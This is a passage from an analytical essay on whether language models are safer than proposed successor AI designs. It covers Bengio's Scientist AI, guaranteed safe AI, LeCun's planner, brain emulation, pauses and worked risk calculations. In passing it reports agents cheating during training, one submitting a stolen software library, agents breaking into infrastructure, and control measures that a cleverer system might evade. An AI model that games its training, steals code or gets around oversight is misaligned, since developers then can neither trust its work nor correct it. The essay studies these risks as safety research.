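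Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved this problem. Their Predictor would express its reasoning as statements in ordinary language and assign each a probability, and training would penalise inconsistencies among them. A hidden aim would then have to pass many consistency checks, although the checks could miss beliefs that never become statements. The warning about honesty concerns agents, and the Predictor is not supposed to be one, so the warning applies in full only if training creates a hidden agent after all. The unmeasured C and R are meant to rule out that possibility.

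### Proving limits on behaviour

Guaranteed safe AI responds to the complaint that nobody understands what goes on inside these systems. Its advocates want a proof about what a system can do, which might hold even if its inner workings were not understood. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check.

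For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the world model might contain equations for supply, demand and equipment faults. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to stay below a set level, and the verifier would have to show that the AI meets this requirement under those equations.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't establish that an AI system is safe. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got around its protections within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory has since helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

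The guarantee covers only what the world model and the specification include. Suppose the verifier proves a failure rate of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important. If the system fails 10% of the time in that case, the overall failure rate is about 0.1%, a thousand times the proven figure. Engineers may be able to keep the chance of an important omission small for an electricity grid. That would be harder for a general assistant, because the world model would have to predict how millions of people respond to the assistant's advice.

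Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once, or definitions that fit one setting. They also maintain that their approach could plausibly stay competitive with systems without a guarantee. Definitions for one setting are the more convincing answer, but they work best for narrow systems, and the successor in this debate is general.

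The largest practical attempt changed course before testing the full idea. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, launched its Safeguarded AI programme to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose because ordinary frontier models had improved so quickly that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default.

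Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the £18 million set aside for that work had gone to mathematical tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on verifying AI outputs such as software, hardware and control systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, and an earlier American military programme had shown that formal verification could make software meaningfully secure. By late 2026, the approach had produced verification tools and promising applications, but no general AI system with a safety guarantee, and it relied increasingly on language models to write the proofs.

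Dalrymple pointed out that a proof is harder to cheat on than a set of tests, because it must hold in every case. Requiring a proof would have stopped some of the cheating OpenAI found in training, but not the agent that submitted a stolen copy of a software library. The copy worked, so it could have been proved correct. To catch the theft, the specification would also have had to cover how the agent obtained the code.

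### Objectives and guardrails built into the planner

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 and now runs a company called AMI Labs. According to Stellar Moments, a website that summarised one of his talks, he complains that nobody can guarantee how language models will behave, because training covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts people might enter. He wants systems that are "safe by design", according to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, rather than language models that developers try to make safe afterwards by fine-tuning.

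His design learns from video and other sensory data as well as text. Its architecture, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what will happen without trying to predict every pixel. Brown University (2026) quotes his explanation that a model able to predict the result of an action can be used for planning. The planner would compare possible actions and choose those that best meet its objective, while guardrails ruled out unacceptable ones. In symbols, it would choose

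a\* = the plan *a* with the lowest cost C(ŝ(a)), among plans for which G(ŝ(a)) is acceptable

where ŝ(a) is the predicted result, C measures how far that result falls short of the objective, and G is the guardrail. Changing the objective would change the plan without retraining the whole system. If the world model and guardrail were accurate, this would remove the hazard that an unusual prompt produces behaviour nobody intended.

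However, both C and G depend on the predicted result, not the real one. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and the planner considers a million harmful plans. The guardrail will then approve about 100 of them. If breaking the rules is a faster way to meet the objective, those plans will tend to score best, so a more thorough search could make the system more dangerous.

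In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues made a related criticism of goal-directed systems in general, arguing that more computing power for planning can amplify a small ambiguity in the safety instructions. Bengio therefore recommends training a predictor with no objective, which is nearly the opposite of LeCun's recommendation to state the objective explicitly. Byrnes's objection to brain-like AGI also applies to LeCun's approach, because somebody still has to write an objective that remains safe when a powerful system pursues it.

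Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun compares the problem to aircraft safety, which engineers and regulators achieved through careful work. The comparison is reasonable for household robots, because engineers could learn from their failures and improve the next version. It is less reassuring about loss of control. Engineers learned a great deal about aircraft by investigating crashes, but a sufficiently bad AI accident might leave nobody able to correct the design.

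AMI Labs has money and research but no product. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put its funding at $1.03 billion and reported that May preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but found current models still brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, a vice-president at AMI Labs, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

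A comparative safety argument that uses LeCun's design should also account for his view of language models. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports that, speaking in Paris in September 2026, he rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence and called language models too limited to lead to human-like intelligence. He thinks his systems would be more capable and easier to control, but that is different from claiming that they would prevent a catastrophe that language models would cause.

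### Comparing a built system with an unbuilt one

Counting known faults would make almost any new design look safer than the technology it is meant to replace. Language models have a long list of known faults partly because hundreds of millions of people have used them and researchers have spent years trying to make them fail. The lists for Scientist AI and LeCun's planner are short because nobody has yet used a full version of either.

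Another reason the alternatives remain unproven is that they have received little attention. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen were about understanding the internals of existing models, and only two were about safety by design. The count excludes unpublished work and doesn't measure quality, but it suggests that the lack of a working alternative is weak evidence that none is possible.

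Language model agents were mostly a design on paper when Brandes and others defended them in 2023, and the systems that developers later built had faults that those careful arguments had not anticipated. Bengio's system might do better, but its supporters can't assume that their arguments will hold once developers build it, since the earlier ones did not.

An analyst can account for the chance that a design's safety argument is wrong. Suppose language models carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and a proposed design carries 2% if its safety argument holds, but 20% if it fails. If the argument holds with probability *q*, the new design's expected risk is 2q + 20(1 − q) per cent, which is below 10% only if *q* is above about 56%. Someone who thinks half of such arguments fail should therefore prefer the language models, even though the new design would be five times safer if its argument held.

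Developers can also fix faults they have already seen. OpenAI could reduce its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by changing the software and instructions around them, because it had seen the problem. The first developers of a new design would have no such experience, so its early versions could be riskier than a mature version. A fair judgement of the new design's long-term merits should allow it time to improve, but people would be exposed to the risks of its early versions in the meantime.

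### How to make the comparison

Researchers should first compare the designs at the same stage of development, which means comparing the 2026 safety case for Scientist AI with the 2023 case for language model agents rather than with the records of the Hugging Face attack. Once LawZero has a small working Predictor, researchers can compare it with a language model trained on the same data with the same computing power. Bengio and colleagues propose some suitable tests, such as whether the Predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody said X" and whether it answers consistently when a question is paraphrased or translated. Researchers should also ask about subjects on which most human writing is wrong, since an honest predictor and a good imitator ought to give different answers.

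The next step is to estimate how much safety each design would lose in order to compete. Suppose the pure version of a new design carries a 2% risk, but there is a 60% chance that commercial pressure turns it into a version carrying 12%. Its expected risk is (40% × 2%) + (60% × 12%) = 8%. If language models likewise carry a 10% risk now, with an 80% chance of changing into a version that carries 15%, their expected risk is 14%. The new design's advantage falls from eight percentage points to six. Adjusting only the language models' risk would make the advantage twelve points, and adjusting only the new design's would make it two.

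Finally, write down in advance which results would count against each position. The table gives a possible starting point.

| Position | What its safety depends on | Tempting change | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and study existing models | Developers comply with the halt | Exemptions for profitable models | Researchers reliably predict new misbehaviour from models' internals |
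| Scientist AI | Training ignores the effects of answers | Rewarding user approval or completed tasks | False reassurances cluster around one harmful plan |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The world model and specification are complete | Leaving out hard-to-model effects | Verified systems often cause harms that their models omitted |
| LeCun's planner | Guardrails hold under pressure from the objective | Longer searches with looser guardrails | Violations increase as the planner searches more |
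| Language models | Readable reasoning and habits learned from people | More training by reward and more hidden reasoning | Violations increase with reward training at equal capability |

The result in the first row would weaken the "dead end" view, but it would not show that a halt was unnecessary, because researchers might learn to predict misbehaviour before they could prevent it.

LawZero's planned guardrail could provide the earliest direct test. Researchers could give the guardrail and an ordinary language-model monitor the same records of agents at work, including some from the Hugging Face attack, and set both to raise the same number of false alarms. If the guardrail missed far fewer dangerous actions, particularly of kinds absent from its training data, that would be a good reason to use it alongside language models. Replacing language models would need further evidence, because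 judging an action another system has proposed is a narrower job than doing the work.

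## Judging whether the present technology delays or hastens its successor

A safer technology can still raise the total risk if work on it hastens a more dangerous one. In 2014, before the debate about language models, Bostrom applied this worry to whole brain emulation, which means copying a person's brain in software. He expected the attempt to produce a different and less safe kind of AI before it produced a working copy.

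### Whole brain emulation and technology coupling

*Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (Bostrom, 2014) describes the procedure. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image them with an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between the neurons, and programmers would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A large enough computer could then run the result as a digital copy of a particular mind.

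Researchers trying to emulate a human brain would learn a good deal about how brains compute long before they succeeded. Programmers could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person's. Bostrom thought this would probably happen before emulation research produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. He preferred AI worked out mathematically from first principles, because its builders would have to understand what they were doing. The builders of neuromorphic AI might get it to work by borrowing from the brain without understanding why it works.

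The link between emulation and neuromorphic AI is an example of technology coupling, in which work on one technology also advances another, even if nobody wants the second. Funders therefore can't fully control what the research they pay for makes possible.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared emulation and neuromorphic AI with "de novo" AI, which programmers design from the ground up. He plotted each route's expected safety against its similarity to the human brain and got a J-shaped curve. Safety first falls, because a more brain-like design is messier and harder to give chosen values, then rises steeply, because a faithful copy of a person already has human values such as compassion. Neuromorphic AI is at the bottom of the curve and emulation is at the top.

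Eth wanted emulation to come first, but supported speeding it up only if this did not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. The table uses invented figures to show why he needed this condition. It assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe if de novo AI arrives first, 30% if neuromorphic AI does, and 10% if emulation does, including the risk from whatever follows.

| Funding for emulation research | De novo first | Neuromorphic first | Emulation first | Average risk |
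|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 22% |
| Mostly helps emulation | 50% | 30% | 20% | 21% |
| Mostly helps neuromorphic AI | 45% | 40% | 15% | 22.5% |

In the bottom row, the funding makes the safest technology more likely to arrive first, but the average risk still rises because the funding increases the most dangerous technology's chances even more.

A funder may be able to find research that helps the preferred technology more than a dangerous related one. Eth suggested nanoscale neural probes, which could record activity inside and between living brain cells. He thought emulation would almost certainly need them, while neuromorphic AI might need only general principles of how the brain works. Bostrom and a colleague had argued, however, that scanning dead brains and experimenting on neurons in the laboratory might be enough for emulation, in which case the probes would matter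 less. Another objection is that the probes would also help neuromorphic AI in its race with de novo AI. Eth replied that emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive close together, so the probes were more likely to change the order of those two than that of neuromorphic and de novo AI, since an advantage of three years, for example, can reverse a gap of two years but not one of fifteen.

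Even if emulation came first, people would probably go on to build de novo AI, which has no human brain to limit it, and would then face a second dangerous transition. *Superintelligence 27* summarizes Bostrom's reasons why the second transition might go better with emulations in charge. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the new AI would be less of a shock, and the gap in ability between the overseers and the AI would be smaller. Bostrom still found it unclear whether emulation would reduce the total risk of the two transitions. Eth was more hopeful, because emulated people could think perhaps a thousand times faster than biological ones and so would have much more time to work on safety. But he also described a scenario in which companies copied whichever emulations were the most profitable workers. Competition in that economy would be fiercer than in ours, and companies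 might neglect safeguards when they built de novo AI.

### How language models could delay a successor

People who expect displacement often say that language models absorb talent and money that might otherwise go into something worse. Shah and colleagues observe that companies have less reason to fund alternatives while the present paradigm keeps producing results, which supports this view.

In 2019, game-playing reinforcement learning agents such as MuZero were among the most impressive AI systems. In a comment on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2*, Ryan Greenblatt says the MuZero approach turned out not to be very useful for the tasks people cared about, and that language models did dramatically better. Language models therefore displaced a technology that Byrnes considers much more dangerous, but only partly, because developers later brought reinforcement learning into language models.

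The effect on talent depends on where researchers would have gone otherwise. Suppose 1,000 people would have worked on other paradigms without the boom in language models. The boom draws 300 of them away but brings 20,000 newcomers into AI. If 2% of the newcomers later move to other paradigms, that adds 400 people, and the successor ends up with 100 more researchers than it would have had. If only 1% move, it ends up with 100 fewer. Nobody has measured this percentage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- or threefold a year, so the number of people who could move is growing quickly.

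The same doubt applies to funding. LeCun's AMI Labs and Bengio's LawZero have raised large sums for designs meant to replace language models. Their founders were famous long before ChatGPT, but investors and governments would probably have provided less if language models had not shown what AI could do.

A related claim is that scaling up a known design is safer than searching for a new one. Scaling does make progress easier to predict. Cunningham and colleagues note that the capability of language models has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used to train them, over a wide range. There is no such trend to extrapolate for a method nobody has discovered. But people can predict how capable a model will be without understanding how it works. Bostrom disliked brute force, as he did neuromorphic AI, because it lets people with enough computing power build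 something they don't understand.

Scaling and searching are also less separate than the claim assumes. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments and other training that never directly became part of a product. The computing power used to train models has grown four- or fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year, which is equivalent to another threefold increase. On a logarithmic scale, better methods therefore account for about 42% of the combined growth (ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5)). Most of this research improves language models and may do nothing for a successor, but a company that can run thousands of experiments a year is well placed to test a new paradigm when somebody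 suggests one.

### Chips and money that a successor could use

Eth found that computing hardware was the only major technology that all three of his routes to AGI would directly require. Hardware probably also couples language models to their successors. The coupling would be weak if a successor ran badly on chips designed for language models, but most of the candidates discussed so far are neural networks and would need similar calculations.

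The number of chips matters most when a new method is still inefficient. Greenblatt expects the first useful version of a new paradigm to waste a lot of computing power. His example is a system that needs 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top human experts. Without large data centres, its inventors might have to spend years making it more efficient before it could compete. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would grow nearly 1,300-fold in six years, enough to offset all the inefficiency in Greenblatt's example.

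Extra hardware could also change who builds the successor. *Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's concern that plentiful hardware gives small projects a better chance, and that such projects are less likely to care about safety. A few companies now own or rent most of the largest AI data centres, which limits this danger for methods that need a data centre that large. Many more groups could use a more efficient method.

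Revenue from language models pays for some of these chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and a technological one, in which progress in one field helps others. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to unlimited growth within six years. Software research is still far from fully automated, since people do much of the research at AI companies.

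The economic loop is easier to see inside AI companies than in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has about tripled each year. But in a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies also get most of their money from outside investors, who expect future profits. If those investors lost money on language models, they would be slow to back another kind of AI, so the successor might lose funding too.

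### Research done with the help of language models

Language models might hasten a successor most directly by helping to invent it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Fortune (2026) reported from the same post that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months.

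All three figures measure activity, which may grow much faster than useful research. Engineers can ship eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. The share OpenAI reported rose 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Estimates of productivity gains are lower. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic staff reported a gain of about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these estimates, think the upward trend is clear but the sizes are hard to interpret.

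They also worked out how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. The condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of better methods on capability > 1

The return to research is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1. The last number is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about seven points, to the index. The feedback is therefore strong enough if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think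 it is rising.

At 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.59, so progress would not accelerate by itself, as it would above the 15% threshold. But language models can hasten progress even below that threshold. If the 9% held steady and the computing power used for training stopped growing, the same model implies that algorithms would eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4, times as fast as growth in researchers and experimental chips alone would allow.

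The estimate is also very uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts nearly linear progress, because each addition of computing power and AI agents brings more repetition and waste. Watching for an acceleration may not settle the disagreement in time. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can start to amplify itself before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be rapid without this amplification.

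None of these measurements separates research that improves language models from research that would replace them. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a model run faster, and to help less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. This suggests that language models speed up their own improvement more than the search for a successor.

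The successor could still arrive sooner. Suppose the next big improvement to language models needs one year of difficult thinking and four years of checkable engineering, while a new paradigm needs six years of thinking and the same four of engineering. If AI assistance makes the engineering ten times faster, the improvement to language models takes 1.4 years instead of five, and the new paradigm takes 6.4 years instead of ten. The relative lead of language models has grown, which might persuade some investors to ignore the alternative, but people have 3.6 fewer years to prepare for the successor.

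The companies' own records would be better evidence. If a company reported how much AI assistance it used for existing designs and how much for new ones, and how often each kind of project succeeded, outsiders could begin to tell whether the present technology is displacing its successor or hastening it. They can't tell this from a single figure for all code, because it combines both kinds of work.

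### Byrnes's answer to keeping language models

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives three reasons for rejecting the proposal to avoid the dangers of brain-like AGI by building AGI from language models instead. He doesn't think language models can become AGI. If they can, he expects them to invent the more dangerous paradigm themselves. Most importantly, he thinks developers could turn language models into AGI only by removing what makes today's models comparatively safe.

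Byrnes first argues that language models will not become AGI. If he is right, nobody can avoid the successor by building AGI from language models. But his argument doesn't settle the question of timing, because people might still want to build more language models as an ordinary technology, and this could delay or hasten the successor in any of the ways already described. Byrnes is unenthusiastic about building more even for this purpose, because he is not confident enough in his forecast to ignore the chance that language models will scale to AGI and beyond.

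**AGIs built from language models would invent the successor.** Byrnes thinks these AGIs would have the same incentives as people to develop a more powerful paradigm. He thinks they might not if they were wiser than humans and better at cooperating, but he does not particularly expect this. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on a milder possibility, that each version of Claude might build the next one without human involvement. A series of Claude versions would not be a new paradigm, but a system asked to build the best possible successor would have an obvious reason to try a different design if it seemed likely to be much more capable.

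One reply to Byrnes comes from the debate about emulation. Bostrom gave some reasons to expect emulations to manage the second transition better than people even if they were no wiser. They could work faster, and the gap in ability between them and the new AI could be smaller. Language-model AGIs might likewise do years of safety research in months, and might understand a new AI better than human overseers could. Bostrom made a similar judgement about improving human intelligence through genetic engineering. He expected it to bring machine superintelligence sooner, but thought it would probably be beneficial overall because more competent people would oversee the transition.

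This reply is weaker for language models than for emulations. An emulation of a carefully chosen person would have that person's values, whereas developers can only hope that a language model has acquired good ones. Eth's warning about competition also applies. If rival companies own the AGIs and instruct them to build better products, faster research may shorten the race without making anybody more careful. The second reason is therefore a strong reason to expect the successor to arrive, but a weaker one for thinking that people would be "in the same boat" when it did, because they might have much better help.

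Byrnes expects that language models would need much more reinforcement learning, as well as open-ended continuous learning, to become AGI. Developers are already using more reinforcement learning. Open-ended continuous learning would be a clearer test of his argument, because it would remove one of the main protections of present models, which is that developers can test a fixed version before releasing it.

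This reason is the most damaging to a comparative safety argument because it does not depend on any new paradigm. If developers have to make language models resemble the successor to compete with it, the argument will be comparing two similar technologies. But a language model that learned half of its relevant behaviour from reward might still be safer than a system trained without human text.

### Greenblatt's reply about a gradual transition

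Greenblatt disagrees with Byrnes about how suddenly the successor would arrive. In his comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that developers could move continuously from language models to something like MuZero, probably by using a language model as one component of the new system, and that they would build weaker versions before a full AGI. He therefore expects that many methods for making language models safe would also work on the successor.

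Byrnes expects much less warning. He guesses that once the new paradigm does anything impressive enough to look like early AGI, it will need zero to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. He thinks most of the difficulty comes earlier. Greenblatt answers that a simple central idea can still take years to exploit. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers have spent many years making them as capable as they are.

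Greenblatt and Byrnes both use Go as evidence. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without imitating human games, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. Greenblatt thinks this makes progress look misleadingly fast. He estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power if developers adjusted the system properly for each level. He also guesses that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human players, passed through the human range much more slowly. If a new paradigm could also learn partly by imitation, it might become useful earlier and improve more gradually. Byrnes doubts that it could. He thinks a person who automatically repeated whatever she heard would learn less well, and he expects something similar of a brain-like AGI.

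How long a 30- to 300-fold increase in computing power takes depends on what share of the world's AI chips the first human-level version uses. If it used all of them, the increase would take about three to five years at 3.3-fold annual growth in supply. If it used only a thousandth of them, its developers could get 300 times as much computing power by taking over existing data centres. The data centres built for language models could therefore turn the gradual transition Greenblatt expects into the sudden one Byrnes fears, even if Greenblatt is right about how much computing power each stage needs.

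Greenblatt thinks safety work on feedback training, interpretability and control would transfer straightforwardly, but the three seem unlikely to transfer equally well. Control means limiting the damage that a possibly disloyal system could do, for example by restricting its access to computers and checking its actions. These measures work whether the system learned from text or from reward, although a cleverer system may find a way around them. Interpretability is the study of a system's internal workings. Its techniques would carry over, but researchers would have to learn to interpret a new kind of system. Feedback training is the most doubtful, because on Byrnes's account it works on language models mainly by selecting good behaviour that pretraining has already supplied.

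A gradual transition strengthens the case for language models because it lets people prepare with systems that resemble the successor. It also weakens the case, because a language model used as a component would directly help build the successor. An advocate who accepts Greenblatt's account should therefore rely less on delay and more on preparation. Researchers could test now whether such preparation carries over by applying a safety method developed for language models to small agents trained entirely by reward.

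### Overhang and the value of a later day

An overhang is unused potential that allows a small further investment to produce a large, rapid improvement. Bostrom worried about hardware overhang, in which large amounts of computing power are already available when somebody discovers how to use them. In 2023 Christiano described a similar danger in software. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models but perhaps only millions on agents built from them. If agents turned out to matter, investment would suddenly rise and AI would improve very quickly.

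He concluded that work on language model agents might cost less time than it seemed to. It would use up easy improvements early, so later investors would find fewer left. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day in this way would return half a day later. He also guessed that an extra day once AI systems were very powerful would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because researchers would have better systems to study. Calling the number of days returned *r* and the value of each later day *v*, the net gain is

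r × v − 1

With Christiano's guesses, this is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. The total time before AGI is still half a day shorter, but the time that remains is more valuable. He considered any value of *r* from 0 to 0.9 reasonable, noted that it might be negative, and thought *v* could be much higher than 2. The table varies both *r* and *v*.

| Days returned later (r) | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
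|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If acceleration now returns no time later (*r* = 0), making later days more valuable doesn't help. If *r* is negative, meaning that progress now causes still more progress later, more valuable later days make the loss worse. Christiano pointed out that *r* must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings AGI exactly one day closer. He thought *r* was probably positive for software and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of chips. His argument therefore supports some kinds of spending on language models and counts against others.

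His estimate for agents has probably become too favourable. It relied on low investment in 2023, but agents have since become a central product of the largest AI companies, so fewer neglected improvements remain. AI-assisted research makes this worse, because an improvement to coding agents now speeds up the search for the next one. That lowers *r*, possibly below zero.

The calculation also measures the time until any kind of AGI, so it is little help in predicting which kind will arrive. Using up the easy improvements in language model agents doesn't use up the undiscovered improvements in brain-like AI. Byrnes thinks that once researchers understood roughly how the brain works out solutions, they could find the details in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. Meanwhile, the companies building agents buy more chips. A policy could therefore reduce the overhang for language model agents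 while increasing it for brain-like AI.

### Whether a pause would change what comes next

Calls for a pause in AI development have made the order in which AI technologies arrive a more urgent question. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. A pause that delayed every kind of AI equally would give people longer to prepare without changing that order. Opponents fear that a pause would hold back language models while other groups worked on something more dangerous.

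The strength of this fear depends on how much computing power the successor needs. Byrnes guesses that the final stage would take at most 30 person-years, which suggests that a small team could finish it while the large companies waited, provided the new method ran on modest hardware. Greenblatt, by contrast, expects somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a single gaming graphics card. Cunningham and colleagues add that better algorithms have historically depended on continued growth in computing power. On that evidence, limiting computing power would slow the search for a successor as well as the growth of language models.

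How a pause affects the order therefore depends heavily on what it covers. This reasoning suggests the entries in the table, but nobody has tested them.

| What stops | Language models | Successor that needs a large cluster | Successor that needs few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training larger language models | Slower | Faster if chips and staff move to it | Faster if staff move to it |
| All training above a computing limit | Slower | Slower | Faster if staff move to it |
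| Growth in the supply of AI chips | Slower | Slower | Little direct change |
| Research on new paradigms | Little direct change | Slower | Slower if inspectors can find it |

The first policy is the riskiest for someone who prefers language models, because it restricts them by name and leaves the alternatives unrestricted. The last policy fits the comparative safety argument best but would be the hardest to enforce, because inspectors would struggle to find five people working on a new idea, even though they can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town.

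Christiano thought that if existing language models could already transform society with better scaffolding, the most important task would be to notice this, slow progress beyond GPT-4 and get the benefits from relatively safe systems. Brandes preferred a similar roadmap. Such a policy might reduce the temptation to build a successor, since customers would still get better products. But agents built from existing models might also help researchers invent the successor, and in 2026 such agents are much better at research than they were when Christiano wrote.

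Eth was sceptical of slowing down dangerous technologies. He thought calls to do so could provoke a backlash in which researchers dismissed every safety concern as alarmism. If only the most cautious groups stopped, the less cautious would do the remaining work, perhaps in secret. He recommended speeding up the safeguards instead, because far fewer people worked on them and each additional person could make more difference. His objection applies most strongly to a voluntary pause by one or two companies. An enforced limit on all large training runs would bind careless companies too, but not a small group that doesn't need a large run.

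The length of a pause also matters if chip production continues. After two years of 3.3-fold annual growth, the world would have about eleven times as many AI chips as when the pause began. Developers who had spent the pause designing better methods could then try them at a larger scale than anyone had before. A pause would lose less of the time it gained, and be less likely to favour an unfamiliar successor, if it limited chip supply as well as the size of training runs and ended in stages.

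## Calculating whether to prefer the present technology

The evidence doesn't settle whether language models delay or hasten their successor, but arithmetic can show how much delay a comparative safety argument needs. The example below uses three probabilities, and every value is invented:

- *c* is the chance that the present technology causes a catastrophe.
- *q* is the chance that the successor arrives within the period under study.
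- *s* is the chance that the successor causes a catastrophe if it arrives.

As in the earlier example with risks of 5% and 20%, people can face the successor only if they come through the present technology first, which has probability 1 − c. So

total risk = c + (1 − c)qs

In the baseline, a policy restricts the present technology so tightly that *c* falls to zero. Developers still pursue the successor, with q = 0.6 and s = 0.30, so the total risk is 0.6 × 0.30 = 18%.

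The other policy is to continue the present technology, with c = 0.05 and the same *s*. If language models draw talent and money away from the successor and *q* falls to 0.4, the total is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.30) = 16.4%, and continuing is slightly better. If their chips and revenue help the successor and *q* rises to 0.7, the total is about 25%, and continuing is seven percentage points worse.

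### The break-even point

The two policies are equally risky at some value of *q* between 0.4 and 0.7. Call the total risk under restriction R₀. Setting c + (1 − c)qs equal to R₀ and solving for *q* gives

q\* = (R₀ − c) / ((1 − c)s) = (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.46

Continuing the present technology is therefore the better choice only if it reduces the successor's chance of arriving from 60% to below 46%, a cut of about a quarter. This is true even though the present technology is six times safer than the successor in this example, with a risk of 5% against 30%.

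The formula also requires the present technology's own risk to be lower than the total risk under restriction, which is 18% here. If c were 0.20, the present technology would still be safer than the successor, but no amount of displacement could justify continuing it.

### Where preparation comes from

Continuing the present technology might also make the successor less dangerous, because people would learn how to oversee powerful systems. If that experience lowers *s* to 0.20, while *s* stays at 0.30 under restriction, the break-even *q* rises to 0.13 / (0.95 × 0.20), or about 0.68. Continuing could then bring the successor a little sooner and still reduce the total risk.

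This result depends on how people learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of risky technologies, distinguishes learning by doing, which requires advancing the technology, from learning by waiting, which requires only time. If *s* falls to 0.20 because researchers have had more years to think, it also falls to 0.20 under restriction. Restriction then carries a risk of 12%, and the break-even *q* drops to 0.07 / 0.19, or about 0.37. The same improvement in *s* can therefore support either side. An advocate of language models who relies on preparation has to show that the preparation comes from using them and carries over to the successor.

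### A third policy

A third option is to restrict the successor directly, for example by limiting research on new paradigms. If developers continue the present technology and such limits hold *q* to 0.2, the total is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.2 × 0.30) = 10.7%, well below the total for either original policy.

| Policy | c | q | s | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the present technology | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 18.0% |
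| Continue it, and the successor becomes less likely | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 16.4% |
| Continue it, and the successor becomes more likely | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 25.0% |
| Continue it, and experience makes the successor safer | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 16.4% |
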